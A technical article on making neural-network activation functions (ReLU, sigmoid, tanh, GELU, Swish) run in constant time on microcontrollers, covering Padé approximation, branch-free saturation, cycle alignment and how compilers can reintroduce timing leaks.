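Programmers of cryptographic software used such tricks case by case before researchers gave them a formal basis. In 2005, Molnar and colleagues modeled an attacker who sees the address of every instruction the processor runs. A program resists this attacker if the sequence of addresses is the same for every secret, as it is with masked selection. Kasper wrote a set of masking functions for OpenSSL, building on earlier work with Bodo Moeller and Adam Langley. The current version of OpenSSL still uses the same formula.

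Machine-learning researchers adopted the idea to protect data on other people's servers. Enclaves, the protected regions of Intel processors that Spielman and colleagues tested, keep even the server's operator from reading a program's memory, but not always from seeing which addresses it accesses. In *Oblivious Multi-Party Machine Learning on Trusted Processors*, Ohrimenko, Schuster and colleagues (2016) designed data-oblivious algorithms, whose memory accesses don't depend on the data, so that several organizations could analyze their combined data without showing it to one another. The algorithms covered neural networks, decision trees and three other methods, and their overhead was several orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier systems that relied on cryptography alone.

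Grover and colleagues showed how much ReLU's branches can reveal in such a setting. They trained a simple classifier on the branch taken for each neuron in a network's last ReLU layers. From the branches alone, it identified encrypted images of handwritten digits with 97% accuracy, compared with 99% for the network itself. For small color photographs, the figures were 71% and 79%. They assumed an attacker with a complete record of memory addresses, which is far more information than timing measurements provide, but each branch gave the classifier only one bit, which a ReLU's running time can also leak.

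Qu, Ateniese and colleagues (2026) use branch-free selection in *TENNOR*, a system that trains networks with up to hundreds of thousands of output neurons inside a virtual machine that Intel's TDX hardware protects from the server's operator. To save time, the system updates only a few of these neurons for each input, and the choice of neurons would reveal information about the input. It hides that choice with oblivious sorting and hash tables, built partly from branch-free copy operations. Training ran 13 to 470 times faster than with Path ORAM, a general method that disguises memory accesses with extra reads and writes. Qu and colleagues exclude timing attacks from their threat model and claim only that the algorithm is oblivious, not that the program remains so after compiler optimization.

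## How can sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish be computed in a fixed number of steps?

A program can use a bit mask to select between results without branching, but it must first compute them, and the usual library functions contain branches. Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish therefore need a substitute for the library's exponential that does the same arithmetic for every input. Tyvodar and colleagues build all four from a single approximation of tanh.

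### Why replace the library functions?

The tanh function in Taylor's *sf_tanh.c*, from a C library for embedded systems, has three main paths. If |x| is below 1, it computes an exponential of −2|x|. From 1 to 22, it computes an exponential of 2|x| and applies a different formula to the result. Above 22, it returns 1 or −1 directly. TensorFlow Lite's sigmoid has similar shortcuts. In the code that Spielman and colleagues examined, it returns 1 for inputs above about 16.6 and eˣ for inputs below −9, and evaluates the full formula only in between.

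Some newer libraries branch less. The exponential in musl, a general-purpose C library, branches only for rare special cases and otherwise combines a short polynomial with one of 32 table entries. But the choice of entry depends on the input, and an observer of memory accesses may be able to exploit this. Spielman and colleagues also found branch-free exponentials in fast mathematics libraries for larger processors, where branches would slow down instructions that handle several numbers at once. They point out that this protection is a side effect of optimizing for speed, and that a small device may have room only for a basic standard library.

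Library functions are also more accurate than a neural network needs, and a less accurate function can be much simpler. According to the comments in musl's code, its exponential is off by at most 0.502 units in the last binary place, and rounding alone can cause an error of up to 0.5.

### A ratio of polynomials for tanh

Tyvodar and colleagues approximate tanh(x) by x times a ratio of two cubic polynomials in x²:

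R(x) = x · (1 + (5/39)x² + (2/715)x⁴ + (1/135135)x⁶) / (1 + (6/13)x² + (10/429)x⁴ + (4/19305)x⁶)

At x = 1, every power of x is 1, so the numerator adds up to 1.13101 and the denominator to 1.48506. Their ratio is 0.76159, which matches tanh(1) to five decimal places.

R is a Padé approximation, a ratio of polynomials whose coefficients make it match a function as closely as possible near one point, here zero. It comes from an old formula for tanh, a continued fraction that goes on forever:

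tanh(x) = x / (1 + x² / (3 + x² / (5 + x² / (7 + …))))

Cutting the fraction off after 13 and simplifying it gives R. The denominator 135,135 is the product of the odd numbers from 1 to 13. Multiplying top and bottom by it turns all the coefficients into whole numbers:

R(x) = x · (135135 + 17325x² + 378x⁴ + x⁶) / (135135 + 62370x² + 3150x⁴ + 28x⁶)

A ratio suits tanh better than the most obvious polynomial. The power series x − x³/3 + 2x⁵/15 − … converges only for inputs smaller than about 1.57 in size, so adding more terms doesn't help at x = 2. R is still accurate there, and its error grows slowly at first:

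| x | tanh(x) | R(x) | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7615942 | 0.7615942 | less than 10⁻¹¹ |
| 2 | 0.9640276 | 0.9640276 | 0.00000001 |
| 3 | 0.9950548 | 0.9950557 | 0.0000009 |
| 4 | 0.9993293 | 0.9993442 | 0.000015 |
| 5 | 0.9999092 | 1.0000098 | 0.0001 |
| 10 | 1.0000000 | 1.0091725 | 0.009 |

The formula has no loops or cases. JUCE (2022), a programming library for audio software, evaluates the whole-number version with seven multiplications, six additions and one division. The number of operations is the same for every x, but whether the division always takes the same time depends on the processor.

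JUCE uses the formula because it is fast. Arablouei, Wang and colleagues (2022), who ran neural networks on collar and ear tags for cattle, use it for the same reason in *In-situ animal behavior classification using knowledge distillation and fixed-point quantization*. Tyvodar and colleagues use the same mathematics because its timing is regular.

### Sigmoid, Swish and GELU

Sigmoid is tanh with a different scale and position:

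S(x) = ½ + ½ · tanh(x/2)

This rearranges the identity that Takatoi and colleagues used to compute tanh from the exponential. The identity is exact, so replacing tanh(x/2) with R(x/2) introduces only half of R's error at x/2. Swish is x · S(x), so it takes one more multiplication, which also multiplies the error by x.

In Arablouei and colleagues' paper, this identity has tanh(x) where it should have tanh(x/2), which may be only a misprint. Anyone copying the formula would get a sigmoid that is twice as steep, with a value of 0.881 at x = 1 instead of 0.731.

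GELU requires a second approximation, because it contains the normal distribution's Φ(x), which has no exact formula in terms of tanh. Tyvodar and colleagues use a common substitute:

GELU(x) ≈ (x/2) · (1 + tanh(z)), where z = √(2/π) · (x + 0.044715x³)

Replacing tanh(z) with R(z) gives 0.84119 at x = 1, while the true value is 0.84134. R's error is negligible there, so the difference of 0.00015 comes from the substitute formula and would remain even with an exact tanh.

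### Saturation without a branch

For large inputs, R stops resembling tanh. It grows roughly like x/28, so at x = 500 it is about 17.9 instead of 1. The remedy is saturation, which means replacing a function by its limiting value or limiting line beyond a chosen threshold:

| Function | Threshold | Result below the negative threshold | Result above the positive threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanh | 4.97 | −1 | 1 |
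| Sigmoid | 9.94 | 0 | 1 |
| GELU | 3.6 | 0 | x |
| Swish | 8 | 0 | x |

An ordinary program would check the threshold first and skip the rest of the calculation if the input is beyond it. *tanh.h* (Seyfert and Schiller, 2017), part of a fast mathematics library, does this. Its double-precision tanh evaluates the same ratio at x/8, then applies the identity tanh(2x) = 2 · tanh(x) / (1 + tanh²(x)) three times to get back to x. For inputs above 20 or below −20, the function immediately returns 1 or −1 because, according to a comment in the code, "branch-free code takes longer to execute". This shortcut skips four divisions, so the running time could reveal that the input was large.

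Tyvodar and colleagues always compute the approximation and then use masked selection to choose between it and the limiting values. When they also limit, or clamp, the input beforehand, an input beyond the threshold becomes the threshold itself. Three calls of tanh then go as follows:

| Step | x = 1 | x = 7 | x = −7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clamp the input | 1 | 4.97 | −4.97 |
| Compute R | 0.76159 | 0.99999938 | −0.99999938 |
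| Select the result | 0.76159 | 1 | −1 |

Without clamping, GELU's x³ term can make the numbers especially large. An input of 500 gives z ≈ 4.5 million, and the sixth power of that is about 8 × 10³⁹, which is too large for the 32-bit format.

### Where should saturation begin?

If the threshold is too low, the program returns the limiting value while the function is still some distance from it. If the threshold is too high, the program relies on R in a range where R has become inaccurate. Tyvodar and colleagues chose tanh's threshold τ so that the two errors are equal:

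|tanh(τ) − R(τ)| = 1 − tanh(τ)

Near the threshold, R is larger than tanh, so the left side is R(τ) − tanh(τ), and the equation reduces to R(τ) = 1, whose solution is about 4.97. The program therefore switches to 1 where the approximation reaches 1, and the output has no visible jump. Arablouei and colleagues give 4.972 as the limit of the formula's valid range and clip the output to 1 or −1 beyond it. JUCE doesn't saturate its tanh, but advises programmers to use inputs only between −5 and 5.

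Since sigmoid contains tanh(x/2), the same rule puts its threshold at twice the value, about 9.94.

Tyvodar and colleagues chose the thresholds for GELU and Swish empirically, aiming for the same balance, but the errors at those thresholds are unequal. At x = 8, the approximation of Swish is off by about 0.00006, while replacing Swish by x gives an error of 0.0027, about 45 times as large. The output therefore jumps by about 0.0026 at this threshold. For GELU at x = 3.6, the corresponding errors are about 0.00024 and 0.00057.

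### How accurate are the results?

Tyvodar and colleagues compared the protected functions with standard versions on two sets of inputs, one from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01 and the other from −500 to 500 in steps of 1. The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared errors, and its square root (RMSE) is on the same scale as the errors. ReLU is missing from the table because its protected version is exact.

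| Function | Inputs | MSE | RMSE | Largest error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | −8 to 8 | 2.93 × 10⁻¹² | 1.71 × 10⁻⁶ | 7.51 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Tanh | −8 to 8 | 6.14 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.48 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.59 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Sigmoid | −500 to 500 | 5.78 × 10⁻¹² | 2.40 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.54 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Tanh | −500 to 500 | 1.72 × 10⁻¹¹ | 4.15 × 10⁻⁶ | 9.08 × 10⁻⁵ |
| GELU | −500 to 500 | 4.45 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 2.11 × 10⁻⁵ | 4.17 × 10⁻⁴ |
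| Swish | −500 to 500 | 2.96 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.44 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.11 × 10⁻³ |

The averages for the wide range are a poor measure of accuracy on realistic inputs, because nearly all the inputs in that range lie outside −8 to 8, where most of the errors are practically zero. Tanh's MSE is 36 times smaller on the wide range than on the narrow one, although the formula is the same. For Swish, two inputs, 9 and −9, contribute about 83% of the total squared error.

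The largest errors are more informative, but a grid of whole numbers can miss the worst inputs. These lie just beyond the thresholds, where saturation has begun but the true function is furthest from its limit. The errors there are easy to calculate from the definitions of the functions:

| Function | Largest reported error, wide range | Input where it occurs | Error just beyond the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
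| Sigmoid | 0.000045 | ±10 | 0.000048 |
| Tanh | 0.000091 | ±5 | 0.000096 |
| GELU | 0.00042 | ±3 | 0.00057 |
| Swish | 0.00111 | ±9 | 0.0027 |

For sigmoid and tanh, the grid came close to the worst case because it happened to include 10 and 5, which lie just above 9.94 and 4.97. For Swish, the grid went from 8, where the program still uses the accurate approximation, to 9, where the saturation error has already shrunk. It therefore missed the true maximum error, which is about 2.4 times the reported one.

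GELU's true maximum error is about 1.4 times the reported one. The largest error on the grid is at x = 3, where the function hasn't saturated, although Tyvodar and colleagues describe the error as concentrated near the saturation threshold. Almost all of that error comes from the substitute formula for Φ(x), which is even less accurate near x = 2.7, between two grid points, where it is off by about 0.00047.

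The narrow range has a finer grid but ends at 8, below sigmoid's threshold of 9.94, so the largest sigmoid error found in it is about six times smaller than the true maximum.

All of these errors are small. For an input just above 8, Swish returns 8 instead of 7.9973. If a program stores values between −1 and 1 as 8-bit fixed-point numbers, neighboring values are 0.0078 apart, about 80 times the largest error of tanh. Such errors probably don't often change a network's answer, although they can add up when each layer passes its results to the next. Tyvodar and colleagues tested the functions individually and give no accuracy figures for a complete network.

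The cattle tags provide some indirect evidence. Arablouei and colleagues used the same ratio for tanh in networks that use motion readings to classify an animal's behavior as grazing, resting or something else. The networks process 256 readings one after another and reuse earlier results at every step, so errors could accumulate. The researchers also reduced the weights from 32 bits to 8. They measured accuracy with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for predictions no better than chance. The reduced networks scored only 0.002 to 0.007 lower, and in a field trial with eight cows they ran in real time with similar accuracy.

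They compare 32-bit with 8-bit weights, however, and don't report the effect of the tanh approximation separately. The networks also contained no GELU or Swish, the two functions with the largest errors.

### Approximations made for speed

Engineers have long simplified activation functions to save time or circuit area. *Accurate and Efficient Hyperbolic Tangent Activation Function on FPGA* (2016) describes several ways to compute tanh on reconfigurable chips. Some designs divide the curve into segments and approximate each with a straight line or a simple curve, while others store results in a table. Most of the table-based designs allowed errors of 0.02 to 0.04, at least 200 times the largest error of the Padé version.

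Networks can apparently tolerate fairly crude approximations of activation functions. The survey *Deep Neural Network Approximation for Custom Hardware* (2019) cites a speech-recognition network that lost only 0.63 percentage points of accuracy when its designers replaced sigmoid and tanh with straight-line segments.

Another option is a single polynomial, which avoids the division. *A Systolic Array Architecture for Nonlinear Activation Functions and Softmax Computation* (2026) describes a hardware design with 16-bit fixed-point coefficients. Its best tanh polynomial has degree 9 and covers inputs from −2 to 2, and its best sigmoid polynomial has degree 5 and covers −3 to 3. Beyond those ranges, the design clips the function. Tanh still rises from 0.964 at 2 toward 1, so any constant output beyond 2 must be off by about 0.018 somewhere. Raising the degree did not always help, because rounding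 the coefficients of the high powers eventually lost more accuracy than the extra terms gained.

On a microcontroller, dividing the input range into segments can bring the timing leak back. If a program splits the positive inputs into eight segments and compares x with each boundary in turn until it finds the right one, an input in the first segment takes one comparison and an input in the last takes seven. The running time therefore reveals the approximate size of the neuron's weighted sum. Computing the segment's number directly and using it to look up coefficients in a table avoids the branch, but the memory address then depends on the input. The program could also evaluate all eight segments and select one result with masks, but this takes more computation as the number of segments grows. The Padé formula covers the whole range between the thresholds in one calculation, so masks are needed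 only for saturation.

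## How are the running times of different functions made equal?

A fixed sequence of arithmetic makes each function's running time regular, but it doesn't make all functions equally fast. To hide which function a layer uses, the programmer has to add work or idle instructions to the faster ones until all of them take the same number of cycles, a technique called cycle alignment. The same technique can equalize the two paths of a single function.

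### Two idle instructions in ReLU

Nakai and colleagues published the simplest method. On their Cortex-M4 board, ReLU took two cycles longer for a positive input than for zero or a negative one. They rewrote the function in assembly language and put two nops on the shorter path, which added 56 bytes to the program.

The added time depends on how many neurons take that path. Their network for handwritten digits has 224 hidden neurons, about 100 of which had positive sums in their example. The other 124 each took two more cycles, for a total of 248 cycles. At 120 MHz, that is about 2 microseconds, or 0.001% of the total processing time.

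Nakai and colleagues tested the added nops by repeating their attack, which uses processing time to find slightly altered images that the network misclassifies. On ten images, one of each digit, the attack needed an average change of 0.135 per pixel without the nops and 0.38 with them. Random noise needed only 0.27, so timing seems to have misled the attacker, but ten images are a small sample. On 1,000 images, the attack on the protected device mostly succeeded with changes of 0.25 to 0.55, and random noise with 0.2 to 0.55, so timing no longer gave the attacker a visible advantage. They think the remaining timing differences came from other parts of the program, such as preprocessing or multiplication.

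This is indirect evidence that the two paths take the same time. Nakai and colleagues give no cycle counts for the paths after the change, and the printed code doesn't show whether the times are equal. In the listing, the path for negative inputs writes a zero and then continues to the instruction that overwrites the zero with the input. The working program presumably jumped past that instruction, and the jump would also take time.

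Nops are also an unreliable way to fill time. According to Arm's *Nop; No Operation* (2010), a page of the Cortex-M4 user guide, the processor might remove a nop before it reaches the execution stage. Arm recommends nops for filling space, for example to move the next instruction to a convenient address. A programmer who uses them to fill time has to measure the running time.

### Balancing the paths or removing the branch

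The ReLU with two nops still contains its branch. In *Libra*, Winderix and Daniel (2024) call this approach balancing. The program keeps a secret-dependent branch, but both sides look alike to an observer. They call the alternative linearization, which removes the branch, as masked selection does. Balancing usually adds less overhead because the processor runs only one side. In their small example, the balanced program runs three instructions and the linearized one runs eleven.

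Winderix and Daniel describe a much more thorough way to balance code paths than adding two nops. Researchers first study the processor and sort its instructions into leakage classes, so that all instructions in a class produce the same side-channel observations. For each class, they then choose a dummy instruction that changes nothing. They use these dummies to fill gaps until every instruction on one path runs at the same point as an instruction from the same class on the other, such as a jump with a jump.

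Nakai and colleagues' ReLU does not meet this standard. One path uses its extra cycles for nops and the other for a jump, so an observer who can see more than the total time might still tell the two paths apart.

According to Winderix and Daniel, researchers have shown balancing to be secure only on small embedded processors with deterministic timing. Larger processors cache recently used instructions and fetch others in advance. The addresses of the instructions the program runs determine what is cached and fetched, and the two sides of a branch have different addresses. Software alone can't hide that difference, so Winderix and Daniel propose changes to the processor.

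In *Eliminating Timing Side-Channel Leaks using Program Repair*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2018) gave both sides of each secret-dependent branch in a cipher the same number and type of instructions, and checked the match in the machine code. On a simulated processor, the cipher still took 88,014 cycles with one key and 87,624 with another. A version without those branches took 90,844 cycles with either key, about 3% longer. Counting instructions is therefore not enough to establish equal timing. The simulated processor had caches and other features that many microcontrollers lack, so the result doesn't show that balancing branches would fail on a Cortex-M4.

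### Giving ReLU more work

Tyvodar and colleagues combine the two approaches. They use masked selection to remove the branches inside each function, and then align the functions' running times.

Sigmoid, tanh, GELU and Swish already have similar running times because all four spend most of their time on the same tanh approximation. The ordinary version of ReLU takes only about 12 cycles, so it has to run about 76 cycles longer to match a common time of 88.

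Tyvodar and colleagues filled that gap by making ReLU also run arithmetic from the tanh approximation, without using the result. They added only a few nops, to remove differences too small to fill with arithmetic. They avoided a long series of nops because, they argue, it would look little like real computation and could produce artificial side-channel characteristics. An observer might then recognize ReLU by its padding.

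The unused arithmetic slows ReLU down only to hide which function is running. It isn't needed to hide ReLU's input, because the ordinary ReLU already took the same time for positive and negative numbers on the board tested. A designer who doesn't mind revealing that the function is ReLU can leave it unchanged.

### The 88-cycle and 108-cycle results

Tyvodar and colleagues again used the chip's cycle counter, with interrupts disabled, to check the alignment. They also placed barriers around the timed code. A barrier stops the compiler or the processor from moving instructions across it, so no part of the function runs outside the timed region.

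The timed region included the function call and the storing of its result, but not generating the input, running the loop or recording the cycle count. Each series began with a warm-up call, because the first access to code in flash memory can take longer. Every input was then timed five times, and all the results were kept without averaging, so an occasional slow call would have remained visible.

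The first test covered ReLU, sigmoid and tanh on 1,601 inputs, from −8 to 8 in steps of 0.01. With five repetitions, that makes 8,005 timings per function. Every call took 88 cycles. The second test added GELU and Swish and used the 1,001 whole numbers from −500 to 500, which makes 5,005 timings per function. Every call took 108 cycles. The table compares these results with the unprotected functions, in cycles:

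| Function | Unprotected, −8 to 8 (average) | Protected, −8 to 8 | Unprotected, −500 to 500 (average and range) | Protected, −500 to 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 12 | 88 | 9 (always 9) | 108 |
| Sigmoid | 221 | 88 | 161 (121–212) | 108 |
| Tanh | 403 | 88 | 157 (122–225) | 108 |
| GELU | not tested | not tested | 103 (96–503) | 108 |
| Swish | not tested | not tested | 174 (134–235) | 108 |

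An attacker who measures a total of 108 cycles can't tell from it what the input was or which of the five functions ran. Taking more measurements doesn't help, although it would help against random delays.

The common time can't be shorter than that of the slowest function in the group, so adding a function can slow all the others. Supporting GELU and Swish raised the time of every call from 88 to 108 cycles, including calls to ReLU. A designer who needs only three functions would do better to align only those three.

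### The price for a network

ReLU slowed down the most, taking 12 times as long in the five-function version as before. Sigmoid, tanh and Swish became 33%, 31% and 38% faster on average. GELU's average rose from 103 to 108 cycles, but its slowest call had previously taken 503 cycles.

Designers often choose ReLU, so the additional 99 cycles per neuron would apply to many networks. For the 224 hidden neurons in Nakai and colleagues' network, they would add about 22,000 cycles, or 0.18 milliseconds at that board's 120 MHz. Judging by the 0.001% figure for the two nops, the whole computation took roughly 0.2 seconds, so the alignment would lengthen it by about 0.1%.

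However, that network ran slowly. It performs about 111,000 multiplications per image in 0.2 seconds, which is more than 200 cycles per multiplication. If a program needed only 10 cycles per multiplication, the same alignment would add about 2% to the running time. As with random delays, this percentage would be even higher for neurons with few inputs.

The other functions run faster because the approximation replaces a slow library exponential. An unprotected program could also save time with the same approximation, as audio software does. Tyvodar and colleagues compare their code only with standard functions, not with such a program, so their comparison doesn't isolate the time that the masks and the alignment add.

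### Why the unprotected times changed between the tests

The speedup from protection also depends on which test provides the baseline. In the three-function test, protection made sigmoid 60% faster and tanh 78% faster. These improvements were about twice those in the five-function test, where the protected functions were slower and the unprotected ones were much faster.

Early exits in library exponentials are part of the reason. The exponential function in picolibc, a C library for embedded systems, exits early for inputs above about 88.7 or below about −104 (*sf_exp.c*, 2017). Sigmoid and Swish both use e⁻ˣ, so with these limits about 810 of the 1,001 inputs in the wide range would lead to an early exit, and none of those between −8 and 8 would.

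The Cortex-M4 probably ran an older version of the exponential function. The newer version is slower on chips like this one because it calculates with 64-bit numbers, and their floating-point hardware handles only 32-bit ones. In *Disable powf/log2?f/exp2?f optimization for single-precision Arm FPU*, Vinschen (2018) posted a change that restores the older code for such chips in newlib, a C library common on Arm microcontrollers. Debian's copy of the older code shows that it also exits early when the result is too large.

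Early exits can't be the only cause, because ReLU has none and also became faster. Even the slowest tanh and sigmoid calls in the second test were faster than their averages in the first, although the wide range includes the whole numbers from −8 to 8. So the unprotected program or its compiler settings must have changed between the tests.

The second program may have computed tanh from an exponential instead of calling the library's tanh. Its tanh and sigmoid took almost the same time, as they did when Takatoi and colleagues rewrote tanh this way. The library's tanh would also have returned 1 or −1 almost immediately for most of the wide range of inputs, but no tanh call took less than 122 cycles.

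Whatever the cause, the percentages are only a rough guide to what another program would gain. The protected times are more informative because they don't depend on which library the compiler supplies.

### Same duration, different instructions

Each protected function runs the same instructions in the same order for every input. The functions also take the same number of cycles as one another, although their instruction sequences differ. ReLU and GELU, for example, both take 108 cycles.

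Equal duration is more fragile than an equal sequence of instructions, because it depends on how long each instruction takes on a particular chip. Suppose one function performs ten multiplications, while another performs five multiplications and five nops. If every instruction takes one cycle, both functions take ten cycles. On a chip where a multiplication takes two cycles, they take 20 and 15, so the running time reveals which function ran. Each function would still take the same time for all its inputs, so the input would remain hidden. Compiling the code differently could also make the functions' running times unequal while leaving each one constant across inputs.

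Equal running times also protect only against an observer who times whole calls. Someone who records power use or electromagnetic emissions may be able to recognize the instructions. Adding arithmetic from tanh to ReLU makes the two functions look more alike in such recordings than adding nops would, but not identical.

Tyvodar and colleagues timed each function in a separate run, with the choice fixed in advance, so the 108-cycle result also doesn't cover the step of choosing a function while the program runs. Their setup matches a device whose program was compiled for one particular network, where the code for each layer calls the right function. Some frameworks instead read a description of the network from a file and use it to pick each layer's function. The number identifying the function is then secret, and an ordinary branch on it could take a different time for each function before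 any of the protected code starts.

### How well the tests cover the inputs

The first test is quite detailed for sigmoid and tanh. Tanh uses the approximation for nearly 1,000 of the 1,601 inputs and saturates for the rest. Sigmoid uses the approximation for all 1,601, because it saturates only beyond 9.94.

The second test is much coarser in the range where the functions use their approximations. Only seven of its 1,001 whole-number inputs fall between −3.6 and 3.6, where GELU uses its approximation. For the other 994, GELU returns 0 or x. Tanh uses its approximation for nine inputs, Swish for 17 and sigmoid for 19. GELU and Swish appear only in this test, so nobody has published timings of them on a finer grid. The finer timings of the other three functions are for the 88-cycle version, which is a different program.

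Seven inputs would be far too few to test ordinary branching code, because an untested input might take a path that none of the seven took. The protected code has only one path, and Tyvodar and colleagues inspected the compiled code of its basic building blocks to confirm this. An untested input could change the running time only if they missed a branch or if some instruction took longer for certain numbers. Whole numbers up to 500 are a weak test for such an instruction because they need at most nine significant bits, while a typical weighted sum uses all 24 that the format offers.

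All of these timings come from one model of board, with each function running on its own. In a complete network, other code runs between the calls and may affect which instructions the chip has already fetched from flash memory. Tyvodar and colleagues list tests on other hardware and on whole networks as future work.

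## Do the compiler and the processor keep the timing constant?

Masks and fixed arithmetic keep the timing regular only if the compiler preserves them in the machine code. Simon, Chisnall and Anderson (2018) point out in *What you get is what you C* that the C standard specifies a program's results but not its running time, so a programmer has no way to ask for constant time. A compiler may turn masks into a branch, or a branch into masks, as long as the results stay the same. The processor can also make the timing vary, because some instructions take longer for some numbers.

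### How a branch appears or disappears

LLVM, the set of compiler components behind the Clang compiler, translates a program into an intermediate code shared by all processors, simplifies that code, and then produces machine code for one type of chip. *Breaking Bad* (Schneider, Lain and colleagues, 2024) follows masked selections through these stages. During simplification, LLVM often replaces the mask, the two ANDs and the OR with a single operation called select, which chooses between two values. An ordinary conditional expression can become the same operation, and from then on LLVM compiles the two in the same way.

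The last stage may implement the selection as a conditional move, as a branch, or by computing the address of the chosen value and reading it from memory. On Intel-type processors, a later step can even turn a conditional move back into a branch, according to *Constant-Time Coding Support* (2025), a proposal to LLVM's developers from the security company Trail of Bits.

A compiler has more reason to use a branch if the branch skips a lot of work. That may be why an ordinary conditional expression gave Tyvodar and colleagues regular timing in ReLU but not in the saturation steps of the other functions. Beyond the threshold, the program doesn't need the tanh approximation, so a branch can skip a division and about a dozen other operations. Schneider and colleagues wrote a small test function in which a true-or-false input can make a division unnecessary. LLVM added a branch to skip the division,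 even on x86-64, one of the architectures where they had found relatively few problems.

Explicit masks stayed branchless at -O1, -O2 and -O3, the compiler's three main optimization levels. Tyvodar and colleagues also put the tanh approximation in its own function, which gave them some control over how the compiler optimized it. They consider -O0, the debugging setting, unsuitable because it doesn't reliably preserve side-channel protections.

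Simon and colleagues also warn against link-time optimization. Normally a compiler handles each source file separately and can't see inside functions from other files, so some programmers put sensitive code in a separate file to keep the compiler from rewriting it. Link-time optimization defeats this trick by processing the whole program together. They report that it typically makes programs 5–10% faster and that large projects increasingly turn it on by default.

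### How often compilers undo the masks

Simon and colleagues wrote the same two-way selection in four branch-free ways and compiled each with three versions of Clang. They tried three levels of optimization, and compiled the selection both as a separate library function and as part of the code that used it. That makes 24 combinations per compiler version. The table shows how many contained a branch after compilation:

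| Clang version | Condition stored as true/false | Condition stored as an integer |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 7 of 24 | 2 of 24 |
| 3.3 | 14 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| 3.9 | 14 of 24 | 6 of 24 |

None of them did with optimization off. Storing the condition as an integer helped because it made the compiler less likely to treat the calculation as a choice. OpenSSL avoids true/false values in sensitive code for the same reason, and at the time it had 37 functions for such work.

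The test was hard because the researchers compiled for the Intel 386, which has no conditional move. A compiler that recognizes a selection has fewer alternatives to a branch on that chip than on a Cortex-M4.

Schneider and colleagues compiled eight cryptographic libraries for six processor architectures, using many versions of the LLVM and GCC compilers. They then ran the compiled programs in an emulator with different secret keys and compared the instructions they executed and the memory addresses they accessed. Of 44,604 planned experiments, 37,818 finished. Among the 5,716 programs that compiled, 429 (7.5%) had at least one secret-dependent branch or other change in control flow, and 368 (6.4%) had at least one secret-dependent memory access. Five of the eight libraries were affected, including HACL\*, whose source code had been formally verified to be free of such leaks.

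These percentages come from a grid of compiler settings, not from the programs people use, and they don't predict how often a masked activation function would fail. The libraries compute mostly with integers, and the less common architectures had more problems. GCC, which Tyvodar and colleagues used, also simplified masks less often than LLVM.

But one of the cases involved armv7, the 32-bit Arm family that includes the Cortex-M4's instruction set. At the size-reducing settings that embedded programmers often use, two versions of LLVM replaced a masked selection in HACL\* with a choice between two addresses. The compiled code had no branch, but the address it read from depended on the secret.

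There is also no reliable rule for writing masks that compilers will keep branch-free. In the 2018 tests, a selection split into several small functions never acquired a branch, while the same calculation in a single function often did. When Schneider and colleagues moved a safe selection into its own function, however, the compiler introduced a secret-dependent operation. They also found more problems with newer compilers, particularly from LLVM 12 onward, so code that passes a check today may fail after a compiler update. Turning optimization off reduced the number of problems but did not remove them all. In one library, the code GCC produced at -O0 still skipped an addition when the carry was zero.

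### Barriers, assembly and compiler support

Trail of Bits' *Constant-Time Coding Support in LLVM* (2025) lists three ways cryptographers currently deal with this: assembly language, bit-mask tricks and turning optimization off.

A common trick is to pass the mask through a value barrier, usually an empty piece of assembly code. The mask comes out unchanged, but the compiler has to assume that the assembly code could have altered it. The compiler therefore cannot rely on the mask being all ones or all zeros, so it has no basis for replacing the selection with a branch. OpenSSL's selection function uses such barriers.

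Writing the selection in assembly language fixes the exact instructions, but every type of processor needs its own version. RustCrypto, a collection of cryptographic libraries, uses conditional instructions in assembly on Intel and Arm chips. On other chips it uses ordinary code, for which its developers make no guarantees. Tyvodar and colleagues decided against assembly because memory alignment and other details of the chip would still affect the timing, so they would have had to test the code anyway.

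Some specialized compilers guarantee that constant-time source code stays constant-time, and others convert ordinary code into constant-time code. Schneider and colleagues note that developers rarely use them, because they support fewer processors and often produce slower programs.

Trail of Bits wants to add the guarantee to a mainstream compiler instead. In August 2025 it proposed a built-in function for Clang that takes a condition and two values, a and b. LLVM would carry the selection through all its stages as a special operation that the usual simplifications leave alone. On chips without a suitable instruction, LLVM's general fallback would compute

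b XOR ((a XOR b) AND m)

where m is the mask. If m is all zeros, this leaves b. If m is all ones, the two copies of b cancel and a remains. The formula is another form of masked selection, but the compiler now has an instruction not to rewrite it.

In December 2025, Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* described the change as under review for a future release. Alexandre was still revising part of it in May 2026, in *Native ct.select support for ARM64*. The LLVM 23.1.0 release notes, from later that year, don't list the change among those to the intermediate code, the Arm-specific code or code generation.

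Even after its release, the function may not help a project like the 2026 one, which used GCC. Trail of Bits also planned at first to support only the older 32-bit Arm instruction set. Several developers pointed out in the discussion that microcontrollers such as the Cortex-M4 run only the more compact Thumb set.

Eli Friedman, an LLVM developer, raised the main objection, which was that protecting the selection alone doesn't stop the compiler from later using the secret in a variable-time operation. He argued for a special data type for secrets, on which the compiler would allow only safe operations, and doubted that cryptographers would be happy with a feature that solved 99% of their problems. Another participant replied that cryptographers now put up with all of the problems and would be thrilled to lose 99% of them. In November 2025, Friedman wrote in *Add __builtin_ct_select for constant-time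 selection* that he was "still generally skeptical".

### Instructions that take longer for some numbers

A selection must also take the same time whatever the two values are, as Tatham (2025) notes in *Add llvm.ct.select intrinsic with generic SelectionDAG lowering*. The compiler can't guarantee this alone, because how long an instruction takes depends on the chip. On some newer Arm processors, the time is constant only while the program has data-independent timing mode switched on.

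Division causes the most trouble. According to Arm, integer division takes a variable amount of time on the Cortex-M4 because the processor stops early if the operands have many leading zeros or ones. Programmers may expect compilers to replace division by a constant with multiplication, but compilers don't always do this. *Smooth, Integrated Proofs of Cryptographic Constant Time for Nondeterministic Programs and Compilers* (2025) reports that compilers kept variable-time divisions in the encryption schemes Kyber and HQC, which led to exploitable leaks.

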